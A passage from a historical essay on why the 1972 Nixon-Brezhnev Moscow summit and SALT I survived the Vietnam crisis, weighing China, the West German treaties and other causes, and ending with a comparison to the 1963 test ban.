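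The next day Brezhnev took Kissinger aside and said that he could not negotiate for the North Vietnamese, although he had made a few personal suggestions. If the North Vietnamese found out about these, he said, it would only make matters worse for the Americans. So he was already doing things for Washington that he wanted to hide from his ally, more than two weeks before Nixon mined the harbours.

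### A gift to the Chinese

On 21 April Brezhnev told Kissinger that a failed summit would be "quite a big gift to the Chinese". The Nixon Foundation presents the remark as a sign that Nixon's China policy had made the Soviets worried and eager to meet. But Brezhnev made it at the end of a long defence against Kissinger's complaint about Soviet arms, which affects what one can conclude from it.

Brezhnev said that Moscow had made no new supply agreements and had no part in planning the offensive. He said he had a list of the weapons it had sent, but that this was not the right time to show it. He claimed that Zhou had visited Hanoi before Nixon's trip to Beijing without an offensive following, but that one did follow when Zhou went again after the trip. He added that the Chinese press, which used to call Soviet aid to Vietnam negligible, was now calling it immense, as was the American opposition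 press. Brezhnev concluded that both were trying to block the summit.

This argument is weak because it does not prove who planned the offensive, but it was convenient for a government that had supplied the tanks. Brezhnev was also talking to a man who had just threatened the summit, so he had good reason to argue against cancelling it, and his remark was partly a bargaining line.

But this was a strange argument to make to Kissinger, because Washington had spent three years courting Beijing and a gift to the Chinese would have done Nixon little harm. The remark mainly revealed to Kissinger that the Soviet Union had something to lose if the meeting failed, which a careful negotiator would have kept to himself. Dobrynin had advised his government the previous July to conceal this kind of worry.

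Brezhnev also kept bringing up China when he did not need to. Early in the first meeting he mentioned Nixon's toast about the future of the world, although he said he had not intended to. Kissinger replied that the press had reported the toast correctly but that Nixon had made it at the end of a long banquet with a great deal of mao-tai, a strong Chinese liquor. Brezhnev raised it again in the private talk the next day, saying it had "circled the world" and caused concern. He called China's wish for world hegemony an obsession that other countries should "localize" rather than encourage.

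The worry therefore seems to have been real, although Brezhnev also used it. It was not necessarily the main reason for holding the summit. In the same conversations he spoke of the historic importance of Soviet-American relations, trade and gas, and how a successful meeting would help Nixon's re-election. He also said that Moscow did not object to better relations between Washington and Beijing, provided they did not harm third countries.

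### The mining and the Soviet debate

Nixon came close to cancelling the summit himself. In a memorandum to Kissinger at the end of April, quoted by the Nixon Foundation, he wrote that he intended to cancel unless the situation improved substantially by 15 May or the Soviets firmly committed to a joint announcement at the summit about ending the war. Kissinger's meeting with the North Vietnamese in Paris on 2 May failed. Nixon feared the humiliation of a Soviet cancellation, but he took the advice of his Treasury secretary, John Connally, to do what the war required and leave any cancellation to Moscow.

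Nixon announced the mining on television on the evening of 8 May. In the same speech he told the Soviet leaders that the two countries were close to major agreements and should not slide back. Kissinger later wrote that the bombing and mining "threatened the entire edifice" that he and Dobrynin had built through the back channel.

The Soviet answer took a few days to emerge. On 11 May the government publicly condemned the mining and demanded that the United States end it, but did not mention the summit. That same day Nixon received the Soviet trade minister, Nikolai Patolichev, at the White House. Patolichev had come to Washington for trade talks, and Moscow had not called him home. When reporters asked whether the summit would still take place, he said he had never doubted it. By 16 May Kissinger was telling Huang Hua that Nixon's visit to Moscow now appeared to be "going forward", according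 to the State Department.

Much of what is known about the argument inside the Politburo comes from memoirs. Dobrynin recalls that Podgorny and the defence minister, Andrei Grechko, opposed receiving Nixon, while Kosygin and Gromyko supported it. Supporters of the summit argued that cancelling it would do lasting damage to relations with Washington, endanger the treaties with West Germany, and in effect give Hanoi a veto over Soviet policy towards the United States. Soviet leaders were already irritated that the North Vietnamese took Soviet weapons but made their own plans.

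Petro Shelest, the party leader in Ukraine, also opposed the summit and lost his post that same month. His opposition was at most one of the reasons Brezhnev removed him, because Shelest had been in trouble for some time over his tolerance of Ukrainian national feeling.

Anatoly Chernyaev's diary gives some idea of how the two camps had lined up before the mining. Chernyaev, a deputy head of the Central Committee's International Department, recorded a Politburo discussion on 8 April of a draft economic agreement with the United States. *Anatoly Chernyaev’s 1972 diary (2)* (2025) quotes Podgorny's complaint that the gas and oil deals made it look "as if we are planning to sell off the whole of Siberia". Brezhnev called on the chief planner, Nikolai Baibakov, who replied that the country had almost nothing else to sell for hard currency and that, without foreign equipment, it could not tap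 one of the main Siberian gas fields for at least thirty years.

Nine days into the offensive, while American aircraft were in action against a Soviet ally, Brezhnev had his officials defend closer ties with Washington. The quarrel Chernyaev recorded was about money and national pride. It shows that Podgorny's doubts about dealing with the Americans went beyond Vietnam, and that he could be outargued.

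The National Security Archive's *Anatoly S. Chernyaev Diary, 1972* (2012) notes that the diary shows Brezhnev clearly in charge of Politburo sessions, unlike in the late 1970s, when he was ailing. This makes it less likely that the summit's opponents came close to winning in May. Chernyaev is a limited witness to the May decision, because he worked mainly on relations with foreign Communist parties and saw the full summit papers only afterwards, when he was asked to help draft a speech.

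### The vote in Bonn

Brandt's treaties with Moscow and Warsaw accepted Europe's postwar borders, including Poland's western frontier. The West German parliament still had to ratify them, and by spring 1972 defections had cost Brandt his majority. On 27 April the leader of the Christian Democratic opposition, Rainer Barzel, tried to bring him down with a vote of no confidence and fell two votes short. The next day Brandt's budget failed on a tie.

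If the treaties failed, the Soviet Union would lose the main results of two years of diplomacy in Europe. Moscow had also tied the 1971 Berlin agreement to the treaties by refusing to sign the agreement's final protocol until Bonn ratified them.

Washington knew how much this mattered, and on 29 April Kissinger telephoned Dobrynin about it twice. According to *Foreign Relations, 1969–1976, Volume XIV*, he said that Barzel's Christian Democrats might be looking for a way out, and he discussed delaying the vote and finding a face-saving formula. He was suggesting that the United States could be helpful with the party, and Dobrynin would have understood that it could also be unhelpful.

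The Bundestag had not yet voted on the Eastern treaties when Nixon mined the harbours, and Brandt needed every vote he had. Government and opposition were working on a joint resolution so that the Christian Democrats would not have to vote against the treaties, and the Soviet ambassador, Valentin Falin, helped settle its wording. If Moscow had cancelled the summit that week, Barzel's party could have argued that the Soviet Union was returning to confrontation and that this was no time for concessions.

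On 17 May the Bundestag approved the Moscow treaty by 248 votes to 10, with almost all the Christian Democrats abstaining. The upper house let both treaties through on 19 May. Nixon landed in Moscow three days later.

The timing strongly suggests that the pending vote in Bonn restrained the Soviet leaders. It explains especially well why they said nothing about the summit on 11 May, since they would not have wanted to give the treaties' opponents ammunition before a close vote. It explains less well why they went ahead with the summit after the vote. Brezhnev could have postponed it on 20 May without losing the votes in Bonn, although this would have caused trouble for Brandt, and the treaties were not yet in force. Patolichev's cheerful visit to the White House also went further than the German vote required, since he could have stayed in Washington without appearing before photographers.

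Moscow had other reasons for wanting the summit, and the German vote kept it from acting rashly when it was angriest.

### Radchenko's argument

In *Detente*, a chapter of his archive-based history of Soviet foreign policy, Radchenko (2024) treats China as the main reason the summit survived. He argues that Nixon's visit to Beijing in February 1972 made Brezhnev see the need to engage with the United States, and that Brezhnev "went out on a limb" to host Nixon despite Vietnam. In his account, the border clashes of 1969 had already increased Moscow's fear of China, and Brezhnev had sought better relations with France and West Germany before he turned to Washington.

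In the ChinaTalk interview, Radchenko dates the change earlier. He says Kissinger's trip in July 1971, and the announcement that Nixon would follow, convinced Brezhnev that he had to get Nixon to Moscow. He adds that the Soviet bureaucracy opposed the 1972 summit and that Brezhnev held it anyway.

Soviet interest in a summit began before Nixon's visit to Beijing in February 1972. Moscow had invited him six months earlier, in August 1971. According to the State Department, Dobrynin also told Kissinger before the Beijing trip that he had just spent three days with Brezhnev, after two days of consultations on Soviet policy towards the United States. Brezhnev was evidently giving the Americans a lot of attention by then. The Beijing visit may still have made him more determined to go through with the summit when the war gave his colleagues a reason to object.

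Kissinger's record of the April talks supports Radchenko's account of Brezhnev's state of mind. Radchenko says that Brezhnev took many of his ideas about China from nineteenth-century Russian writing, which was full of stereotypes about the untrustworthy East. On 21 April Brezhnev told Kissinger that he had found an 1894 study of the Chinese character by a geographer named Maximov, and that no Soviet or American institute could produce anything better about China today. He also said that the Chinese planned to shoot him, hang Kosygin and boil Anastas Mikoyan, a retired Soviet leader, alive. He was more or less joking, but his remarks suggest that he often thought about China.

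Some of Radchenko's reviewers think he relies too much on the personalities of leaders. In *Book Review Roundtable* (Pomar, Stoner and colleagues), Kathryn Stoner objects that this approach neglects economics, ideology and domestic politics. The objection has some force here, because an account of Brezhnev's fear of China can easily leave out the Bundestag. But if Brezhnev did override several powerful colleagues, his personal fears mattered more in May 1972 than they would have in an ordinary committee decision.

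China may also have helped the summit survive in a way that does not depend on fear. In an interview, Radchenko says Brezhnev increased aid to Vietnam partly to answer Chinese charges that Moscow was selling out Communist movements. This supports the US analysts who blamed the rivalry with China for Moscow's hard line in 1965.

By May 1972 the Chinese were in no position to make that accusation. Mao had welcomed Nixon during the same war, and Kissinger acknowledged to Brezhnev that American aircraft had bombed on 19 and 20 February, just before Nixon landed in Beijing. China did not break with Washington over the spring escalation either. Huang Hua met Haig on 26 April to hear about Kissinger's talks in Moscow and met Kissinger on 16 May, eight days after the mining. If Brezhnev had cancelled the summit, he would have punished Nixon for something Beijing was prepared to tolerate and left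 China as the only Communist power on good terms with the United States.

Rivalry with China would help to explain why American bombing of North Vietnam froze relations with Moscow in 1965 but did not stop the summit in 1972. The rivalry pushed the Soviet Union away from Washington while Beijing was the more militant power, but drew it closer once Beijing had made its own peace with Nixon. This explanation is inferred from the circumstances, though, and Dobrynin's account of the debate gives more weight to Hanoi and Bonn. The most reasonable conclusion is that China made cancellation considerably less attractive, while the German vote made it dangerous just when it was most likely. Moscow might well have held the summit for either reason alone.

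### How submarine missiles came into the freeze

Holding the summit and making concessions on its terms were separate decisions. The Soviet position on submarine-launched missiles is a useful test of whether China affected the terms, because Moscow changed that position during the same visit on which Brezhnev talked so much about the Chinese.

The understanding of May 1971 had left unclear whether the freeze would cover submarines, and the Soviets wanted to keep them out. They were building missile submarines quickly, while the United States had no new ones due for several years. A freeze on land-based missiles alone would have let the Soviet submarine fleet grow without limit, so the American military insisted on including submarines.

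Kissinger used the war to press the Soviets to give way on SALT. On 21 April he told Brezhnev that the latest Soviet back-channel proposal still excluded submarine-launched missiles, and that American military men had "an almost religious conviction" on the subject. He added that if North Vietnam won with Soviet arms, Nixon could not come to Moscow and then announce a concession to the country that had supplied them.

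The next day they did, at least in principle, when Brezhnev produced a paper that accepted a limit on submarine missiles, with the Soviet ceilings that later went into the Interim Agreement. The Soviets justified their higher numbers partly by counting the submarines of America's NATO allies, an argument that Washington never accepted.

Moscow's concession was smaller than it seems. To go from its starting level of 740 submarine launchers to the ceiling of 950, the Soviet Union had to retire 210 older launchers. It had about that many early ICBMs, which were slow to fire and easy to destroy, so it could replace obsolete missiles with modern ones at sea. Smith complained in his memoirs that the ceiling was close to what American intelligence expected the Soviets to build in five years anyway. He also thought Kissinger himself had given Dobrynin the high figures.

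Moscow therefore agreed to include submarines in the freeze, and Washington accepted limits that hardly affected the Soviet building programme. The Americans did gain something from the exchange rule, which required the Soviets to give up old missiles as they built new submarines.

Work on the agreement continued through the Vietnam crisis. The Office of the Historian's *Kissinger's Secret Trip to Moscow and Aftermath, April 19–May 17, 1972* lists three presidential decision memoranda on SALT from those four weeks and a series of private messages between Kissinger and Smith. Some details were still open when Nixon arrived in Moscow. Kissinger argued there with Gromyko and Leonid Smirnov, the official in charge of Soviet arms production, about which older submarines counted and at what point the exchange of old launchers for new ones had to begin. They settled the last points on 26 May. The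 delegations in Helsinki hurried to finish the text and flew it to Moscow, where Nixon and Brezhnev signed it at about eleven that night.

Nothing in these exchanges ties the submarine settlement to China. Kissinger argued from Vietnam and the views of the American military, and the Soviets argued in their paper from the size of NATO's fleets. Brezhnev's concession on submarines was small, and any reason for wanting a successful summit could have led him to make it, including trade, the German treaties or fear of China.

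Nixon wanted much more from Moscow on Vietnam, and the Soviet response was a good test of how far China had weakened Moscow's position. Brezhnev passed messages to Hanoi and urged both sides to keep talking, but he did not stop the offensive or promise to cut off supplies. During the summit, he, Kosygin and Podgorny took Nixon to a dacha outside Moscow, berated him over the war for about three hours, and then had dinner with him.

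## Other explanations for SALT I

The strongest evidence against crediting China with SALT I is that Moscow had agreed to arms talks by the summer of 1968, before Soviet and Chinese troops fought on the Ussuri and before Nixon won the presidency.

On 2 May 1968 Johnson wrote to Kosygin proposing that they announce talks on offensive and defensive missiles while the United Nations was debating the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Kosygin answered on 21 June that his government attached great importance to restraint in the arms race. The next day Johnson suggested making the announcement on 1 July, and Kosygin accepted on 27 June, according to the State Department.

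The Politburo then went beyond general consent and approved a specific proposal on 18 August. *Text of letter from Chairman of the USSR Council of Minister* (Kosygin, 1968) proposed that special delegations meet in Geneva on 30 September to discuss limiting and then reducing both offensive delivery systems and missile defences. Kosygin enclosed a draft announcement. Moscow had therefore already accepted an agenda that coupled offence with defence, although it later tried to reach an agreement on ABMs alone.

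Some people who worked on the problem thought that talks in 1968 could have achieved more than SALT I did. Raymond Garthoff, a State Department official who later wrote histories of détente, argues that Johnson and his Secretary of State, Dean Rusk, would have been willing to propose a complete ban on MIRVs and ABMs. Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, adds that the delegation's instructions allowed for this possibility, because negotiators were to refer any Soviet offer to halt MIRV tests back to Washington. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed a ban, and the United States had conducted its first MIRV flight test two days before the Politburo approved Kosygin's letter. Johnson would have faced strong opposition at home even if Warsaw Pact troops had not invaded Czechoslovakia.

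The 1968 exchange does not show how Soviet leaders would have behaved without the quarrel with China, because the split was already deep by then. It also does not show how long the talks would have lasted, and governments often agree to negotiate but fail to reach an agreement.

### Strategic parity

The usual explanation for Moscow's change of mind in 1968 is that the Soviet Union was catching up with the United States. A freeze preserves the existing balance of forces, so the weaker side has a reason to refuse one until it has built more weapons.

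Soviet behaviour in the 1960s fits this explanation well. As Kieninger recounts, Moscow rejected an American proposal for a freeze in 1964, when it was far behind. Johnson tried again in January 1967, and five weeks later Kosygin agreed in principle to an exchange of views. But when the two met at Glassboro, New Jersey, that summer, Kosygin refused to discuss strategic arms or changed the subject whenever Johnson raised them. He had no authority from the Politburo to bargain, and Kieninger thinks the leadership wanted to reach parity first.

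At the end of 1966 the Pentagon expected the Soviet Union to have at most about 550 ICBM launchers by the middle of 1968, compared with 1,054 in the United States. It had badly underestimated the Soviet programme. By autumn 1968 American intelligence put the Soviet force at about 900, according to a *National Intelligence Estimate* since published by the State Department. Kosygin therefore accepted talks when the Soviet Union was still somewhat behind but could expect to catch up soon.

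If parity was the main cause, talks should have become possible in about 1968 and not much earlier, as they did. Parity also helps explain why each side could accept a freeze on its existing launchers. But it cannot explain why Moscow invited Nixon in August 1971 rather than six months earlier, or why Brezhnev still received him after the United States mined Haiphong.

The Soviet build-up might also explain some of the silence in summer 1969, which otherwise looks like an effect of the border fighting. The Soviet Union was still adding silos, so it lost little by waiting. But the Soviets had been asking for a date that spring, when they had even more silos left to build, which weakens this explanation.

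### The cost and doubtful value of missile defence

Missile defence is the best explanation of what the two governments agreed to. Johnson proposed talks in December 1966 largely because the Soviet Union was building an ABM system around Moscow, and he would soon have to decide whether to build one too. McNamara advised him to hold off, and Johnson admitted that doing nothing might cause "a helluva political crisis". After the Glassboro summit failed, he gave in and ordered the Sentinel ABM system.

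Nixon's replacement, Safeguard, survived by one vote in August 1969, when Vice President Spiro Agnew broke a Senate tie to defeat an amendment prohibiting it. The vote gave Nixon something to bargain with, but the narrow margin suggested that he might not be able to keep it for long.

The Soviet leaders had reasons of their own to want limits. Their ABM system around Moscow was apparently not very effective, according to *The Trend toward Soviet-American Détente*, a chapter of *Three and a Half Powers*, and the United States was about to start a system that it could expand. In *Detente: The View from the Kremlin* (1974), CIA analysts wrote that Soviet supporters of détente probably argued that the ABM Treaty had checked a competition in which the Americans held a commanding technological lead.

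This last piece of evidence is weaker than it looks, because the analysts were reconstructing the arguments two years after the treaty and called their own account "overly rationalized". Moscow's December 1970 proposal to limit ABMs alone is better evidence.

According to this explanation, the United States and the Soviet Union could have signed an ABM agreement in 1970 or 1971, but Nixon and Kissinger also insisted on a missile freeze, and the delay had nothing to do with China.

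Domestic politics also gave the Pentagon a reason to prefer a low limit on ABMs to a ban. In July 1970 the deputy secretary of defence, David Packard, told Kissinger that it would be easier to defend MIRVs before Congress if the Soviets kept an ABM system around their capital. The Pentagon had justified MIRVs as a way to get through Soviet defences, and a complete ban on ABMs would have removed that justification. This is at least as convincing a reason for keeping the limit above zero as the need to stop a few Chinese missiles.

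### Soviet economic needs

Writers sometimes treat two economic explanations for SALT I as one. One is that Moscow wanted to spend less on weapons. The other is that it wanted Western trade, credit and technology, and needed good relations with Washington to get them.

American intelligence suspected the first motive as early as autumn 1968, when analysts thought the Soviets saw arms control as a possible way to save resources and protect their improved strategic position. Another *National Intelligence Estimate* (1968), dated 31 October, forecast growing competition for resources within the Soviet armed forces and between military and civilian programmes, though both estimates were inferences by outsiders.

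Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, worked on the Foreign Ministry team that prepared for the summit. By his account, a new generation of Soviet military leaders understood that SALT could reduce spending on strategic weapons and give the country a "breathing space" to narrow the technological gap. *United States-Soviet Summits 1972-1979* (Noring, Mabon and colleagues, 1985), a once-secret study by State Department historians, presents this account alongside an objection from Helmut Sonnenfeldt, who worked for Kissinger and pointed out that Soviet arms spending never levelled off.

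That is a serious objection to the claim that SALT saved money, but a weaker one to Shevchenko's account, because Soviet leaders could have hoped for savings and then failed to make them. Still, the Interim Agreement let Moscow keep building modern submarines and replace old missiles with better ones, which is an odd agreement for a government that mainly wanted to save money.

The evidence for the second motive is better. In January 1972 Brezhnev wrote to Nixon asking for "positive decisions" on trade at the summit, and Dobrynin told Kissinger that the Kremlin was "eager" to have trade and SALT agreements ready to sign. Kissinger regarded most economic dealings as favours to the Soviets and wanted to grant them last, so he discouraged his own government from concluding talks on trade, grain and Siberian gas before the summit. When Nixon mined the North Vietnamese harbours in May, the Soviets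 still had not received what Brezhnev had asked for, and cancelling the summit would have made it harder to get.

Economic need should have pushed Moscow towards Washington gradually, without giving it a reason to act in any particular month. *The Trend toward Soviet-American Détente* dates the economic strain from the second half of 1970 and attributes it partly to the cost of reaching parity. That is too late to explain Kosygin's letters of 1968, though it might help explain Soviet interest in finishing an agreement. The chapter also cites the poor Soviet harvest of 1972 as a reason for Moscow's reasonableness at the summit, but farmers gathered most of that harvest after the summit.

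### Recognition as an equal

Other historians emphasise prestige. The Soviet Union had spent decades as the weaker superpower, and Brezhnev wanted the Americans to treat it as an equal. The historian Vladislav Zubok writes of a "Brezhnev factor" in détente. He argues that Soviet behaviour in the 1970s was an extension of Brezhnev's conservative ideological regime rather than a consistent policy. If he is right, it would be a mistake to look for a single strategic calculation behind SALT, and Brezhnev's own wishes matter more.

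The clearest evidence is the Basic Principles of US-Soviet relations, which Nixon and Brezhnev also signed at the summit. It stated that the two countries would avoid war and act with restraint. Americans paid it little attention. According to Noring and colleagues, the Soviets considered it very important because they saw it as American recognition of their full equality as a superpower.

The Soviet desire for recognition is hard to separate from rivalry with China. For months the Soviets urged Kissinger to visit Moscow secretly before the summit because he had made a secret visit to Beijing, and they wanted the same treatment as the Chinese, or better. If they had cared only about their standing with Washington, they might still have wanted him to visit, but they would have had no reason to want the visit kept secret. Reviewers in the *Book Review Roundtable* on Radchenko's history identify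 an "insatiable thirst for recognition and security" as one of its dominant themes, and Radchenko also gives China more weight than almost anyone else does.

This explanation does not account for Brezhnev's delay in agreeing to a summit, which Nixon had been offering since 1970. If Brezhnev wanted an American president to treat him as an equal, he could have accepted at once. He may not yet have had a secure claim to represent the Soviet Union abroad. In the Bulgarian-language article *The Role of the "China Card" in Soviet-American Relations* (2018), Ivana Nikolova draws on Dobrynin's memoirs to say that Brezhnev and Kosygin were competing for that role. The party congress of March and April 1971 settled the competition in Brezhnev's favour.

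This explanation predicts that Soviet diplomacy would become more active in April 1971, and it did. The back-channel talks on SALT sped up after Dobrynin returned from the congress, three months before Nixon announced his trip to Beijing. But planning for the summit remained stalled until August. The congress may have allowed Brezhnev to pursue a summit, while Berlin and China affected when he agreed to one.

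### Vietnam, Congress and the 1972 election

Nixon did not care much about arms control for its own sake. On 6 May 1972, less than three weeks before he signed SALT I, he told Kissinger, "I couldn't care less about it". Many of his reasons for wanting an agreement were domestic.

According to the Carnegie Endowment, James Cameron's *The Double Game* examines how Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon each struggled to reconcile private convictions about the nuclear arms race with public opinion. Nixon privately believed that the United States should regain superiority. The historian Francis Gavin, whom Kieninger quotes, thinks Nixon recognised that Americans "did not have the stomach" for a faster arms race after years of war in Vietnam. If Congress would not pay for more missiles, the next best option was to stop the Soviets from building more.

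This made the American side more eager on some points than the Soviets could understand. In March 1972 Kissinger suggested that the Soviet Union might keep more than fifty missile submarines while the United States kept 41. Dobrynin asked how he would justify such an unequal agreement to the American public. "There must be some angle," he said. "What is it?" Kissinger answered that there was no angle, only serious concern about submarines. American officials knew that the inequality would be hard to sell. The day before the signing, one of them, Marshall Wright, warned that most voters would not accept the excuse that the Soviet Union had a building programme and the United States did not, and would ask why the United States lacked one.

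Nixon also became more interested in a summit when he was in political trouble. In 1969 he did not want to meet the Soviets until there was an agreement to sign. After he sent troops into Cambodia in April 1970 and his popularity fell sharply, he began to press for a meeting. Kissinger wrote that Nixon was "tormented by antiwar agitators" and thought a dramatic peace move would paralyse them.

Domestic politics therefore gave Nixon reason to seek a summit in 1970 and again before the election of November 1972, and he did both. But it cannot explain how the Soviets responded. Dobrynin answered the first bid by raising other issues, such as the Middle East and European security, and Kissinger believed the Soviets wanted progress on them in exchange for a summit. The more Nixon appeared to need the meeting, the more the Soviets could ask for in return. Nixon was also willing to risk the summit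 despite the coming election, since he mined Haiphong two days after telling Kissinger how little SALT meant to him.

### How much weight historians give China

Jussi Hanhimäki, who wrote a study of Kissinger's diplomacy, is among the most sceptical. Nikolova quotes his judgement that worry about Washington and Beijing directly explains Soviet caution in only a few cases after 1971. His main argument is that the breakthroughs on SALT and Berlin came before Nixon announced his trip to China. Garthoff's belief that a stricter agreement was possible in 1968 also supports this view, because it implies that the two superpowers had enough reason to limit their weapons before China became an American partner.

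At the other extreme, Kissinger wrote that the triangular relationship opened the way to a series of breakthroughs, including the agreement on access to Berlin. Sonnenfeldt and Shevchenko agreed with him that the opening to China hastened the summit. Kissinger and Sonnenfeldt had helped make the policy and had an interest in its success. Shevchenko's account is more useful because he was on the Soviet side, but he was recalling events years after defecting to the United States, and he cited arms spending as well as China. The study that reports his view should not count as separate confirmation, because it was written without access to presidential records and relied heavily on Kissinger's memoirs for the back channel.

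*The Trend toward Soviet-American Détente* also argues that the Soviet leaders' most important worry was probably an American deal with Beijing, signs of which they saw from late 1970. According to the chapter, Brezhnev secretly offered China a nonaggression pact in February 1971, and the Chinese rejected it. That would suggest that he was trying to repair relations with Beijing before he turned fully to Washington.

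The chapter is less reliable on the summit. It treats the American announcement on 5 October 1971 that Kissinger would return to Beijing as the cause of the announcement a week later that Nixon would visit Moscow. Documents published since then show that the Soviets had already invited Nixon in August. The order of the public announcements misled a careful observer, so there is good reason to be cautious about other arguments from timing.

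Nikolova rejects both extremes. Against Hanhimäki, she argues that Washington was already playing the China card in summer 1969, because from then on the Soviets never stopped wondering what the Americans were doing in Beijing. She also thinks the SALT understanding of May 1971 settled only what the two sides would negotiate and when. They still had to decide how many ABM sites and submarine missiles to allow, and settled most of this in April 1972, after Nixon's visit to Beijing.

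Her second point is stronger. The Soviets were wondering about China, but they did not necessarily change their policy because of it. If the hardest questions were still open in 1972, however, the opening to China could have affected how they were settled. She still does not think it forced Moscow into large concessions. She regards the final terms on ABM sites and submarines mostly as compromises, and points out that the talks would not have dragged on for years if the Soviets had been as vulnerable as the Americans believed.

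She also cites Egon Bahr, the West German negotiator, as a witness to Soviet haste. After Nixon's announcement in July 1971, Bahr reported that the Russians he dealt with looked very worried and that Moscow seemed to want as many agreements as possible before Nixon went to Beijing. His report is useful because it does not depend on Kissinger's or Dobrynin's version of their meetings. But Bahr wanted a Berlin agreement quickly, which gave him a reason to tell Washington that the Soviets were ready for one.

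Nikolova's most original finding is that the China card helped in Europe and in relations between the superpowers but did harm in Asia. The Soviets feared that Washington and Beijing were making secret agreements and responded by strengthening their position around China. On 9 August 1971 they signed a treaty of friendship with India, one day before Dobrynin delivered the invitation to Nixon. In December India went to war with Pakistan, China's ally, and the White House leaned towards Pakistan. Podgorny had visited Hanoi in October, signed a new agreement on military supplies and promised support until North Vietnam won completely. American analysts concluded that Moscow was trying to encircle China.

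If this is right, the opening to China gave the Soviets a reason to invite Nixon to Moscow, but also a reason to arm North Vietnam more heavily before the offensive that nearly led both governments to cancel the summit. The second effect is easy to exaggerate, since Moscow had armed Hanoi for years before Kissinger went to Beijing and the North Vietnamese had their own reasons to attack. But historians who credit triangular diplomacy with saving the summit should also consider that it may have helped put the summit at risk.

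Without the American opening to China, the United States and the Soviet Union would probably still have agreed to SALT I, with similar limits, but it is less likely that Nixon and Brezhnev would have signed it in Moscow in May 1972.

### The causes compared

The table compares the causes, including Berlin and the West German treaties, the main alternatives to China as explanations for the summit's timing and survival. Evidence is "direct" if a document from the time or a participant connects the cause with the decision, and "circumstantial" if the connection rests on timing or on outsiders' inferences. "Missing" means the historians and participants discussed above offer no specific evidence of a connection, though archives may hold some.

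| Cause | Start of the talks | Terms | Date of the summit | Survival of the summit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic parity | Circumstantial: Moscow accepted talks as its ICBM force caught up | Circumstantial: both sides could accept a freeze near existing levels | Missing | Missing |
| Cost and doubtful value of missile defence | Direct for Johnson, who wanted to avoid an ABM race | Direct for Moscow's wish to limit ABMs first; circumstantial for its reasons | Missing | Missing |
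| Soviet economic needs | Circumstantial: US intelligence estimates | Circumstantial and weak, since arms spending did not level off | Direct, from memory: Shevchenko | Circumstantial: Moscow still wanted trade agreements |
| Wish for recognition as an equal | Missing | Direct for the Basic Principles; missing for the missile limits | Circumstantial: diplomacy sped up after the party congress | Circumstantial: Brezhnev had staked his prestige on détente |
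| US domestic politics | Direct for the delay: the change of president and Nixon's review | Direct: Packard's advice about Congress | Direct for Nixon's wish to meet before the election; missing for the Soviet answer | Direct for Nixon: Connally's advice to leave any cancellation to Moscow |
| Berlin and the West German treaties | Missing | Missing | Direct: Dobrynin's cable of February 1971 | Direct, from memory: Dobrynin's account of the Politburo debate |
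| China | Direct but second-hand for part of the 1969 delay: Soviet officials' remarks to foreigners | Direct for the failed proposal on provocative attack; circumstantial for the ABM limits | Direct, from memory: Shevchenko; circumstantial: the invitation came within four weeks of Nixon's announcement | Direct for Brezhnev's worry, but circumstantial for its effect on the decision |

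## The same three powers in 1963 and 1978–79

If rivalry with China regularly pushed the Soviet Union into arms agreements with the United States, it should have done so in years other than 1971 and 1972. The superpowers signed two other important nuclear agreements while Moscow and Beijing were enemies: the Limited Test Ban Treaty in August 1963 and SALT II, the successor to SALT I, in June 1979. In 1963 the quarrel with China probably made it easier for the Soviet leaders to sign. In 1979 the American opening to China did not visibly hurry them and may have slowed them.

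### Two negotiations in Moscow

By 1963 diplomats had been discussing a ban on nuclear tests for five or six years. They could not agree on underground explosions, which are hard to tell from earthquakes. The Americans wanted to inspect suspicious sites on Soviet territory, and Khrushchev thought the inspectors would be spies. A partial ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water needed no inspectors, because other countries could detect such tests from a distance. The United States and Britain had proposed a partial ban on 27 August 1962, but Khrushchev did not agree to one until July 1963.

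By then Moscow was also negotiating with Beijing, and those talks were failing. A Chinese delegation led by Deng Xiaoping had come in early July to argue about ideology. On 14 July the Soviets published a 35,000-word reply to the Chinese charges. The next day, the CIA's *The President's Intelligence Checklist* (1963) reported that the two delegations seemed unable even to find a formula for ending their talks.

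That same day, Khrushchev received Kennedy's envoy, Averell Harriman, and Britain's representative, Lord Hailsham. He withdrew an earlier offer of two or three inspections and accepted a partial ban. According to the State Department, the negotiators initialled the treaty ten days later, on 25 July, and it entered into force on 10 October.

Other things besides the quarrel with China had changed since August 1962. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments, and on 10 June 1963 Kennedy had given a conciliatory speech that Khrushchev praised highly to Harriman. Khrushchev also wanted to spend less on missiles. He told his visitors that he planned to put 5.8 billion roubles into making fertiliser, though he insisted he was not short of money.

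The quarrel with China most likely made the treaty easier for Khrushchev to sign. In August 1962, after Secretary of State Dean Rusk proposed an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, the Soviets told the Chinese about it privately. *Soviet Attitude Toward Chinese Communist Acquisition Of A Nuclear-Weapons Capability* (Hughes, 1963), a memorandum by the head of the State Department's intelligence bureau, reports that Beijing sent three written protests over the next ten months. While Khrushchev still hoped to mend the alliance, he had some reason to take these protests seriously. Once the Soviet and Chinese parties were insulting each other in print, he had much less to lose by signing with the Americans. This is an inference from the timing, which the missile crisis might explain just as well.

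### What Kennedy wanted from Khrushchev

On 22 January 1963 Kennedy told the National Security Council that the main purpose of the test ban talks was "to halt or delay" China's development of a bomb. Harriman wrote to him the next day that the superpowers could together compel China to stop, by threatening to destroy its nuclear facilities if necessary.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff studied how to make China accept a test ban. In April, according to Burr and Richelson's *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000), they sent the Pentagon a list of measures that ranged from propaganda to the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. The chiefs thought it unrealistic for the United States to use open force alone, since China might retaliate and would not necessarily keep a promise made under duress. They believed that if the Soviets cooperated, air strikes might make China acquiesce quickly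 rather than lead to a wider war.

Accounts differ on how serious Kennedy was. William Foster, director of the US arms control agency, remembered him wondering aloud whether "an anonymous airplane" could take out the Chinese plants. Unredacted's *the possibility of an accidental drop on chinese nuclear facilities* (2014) treats Foster's recollection as further evidence that senior officials were interested in action, even in arranging an "accidental" bombing with Moscow. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later dismissed the idea as talk without "serious planning or real intent". But Bundy himself had tried to interest the Soviets. Over lunch on 17 May 1963, he proposed a private exchange of views on the Chinese programme to Dobrynin, already the Soviet ambassador in Washington.

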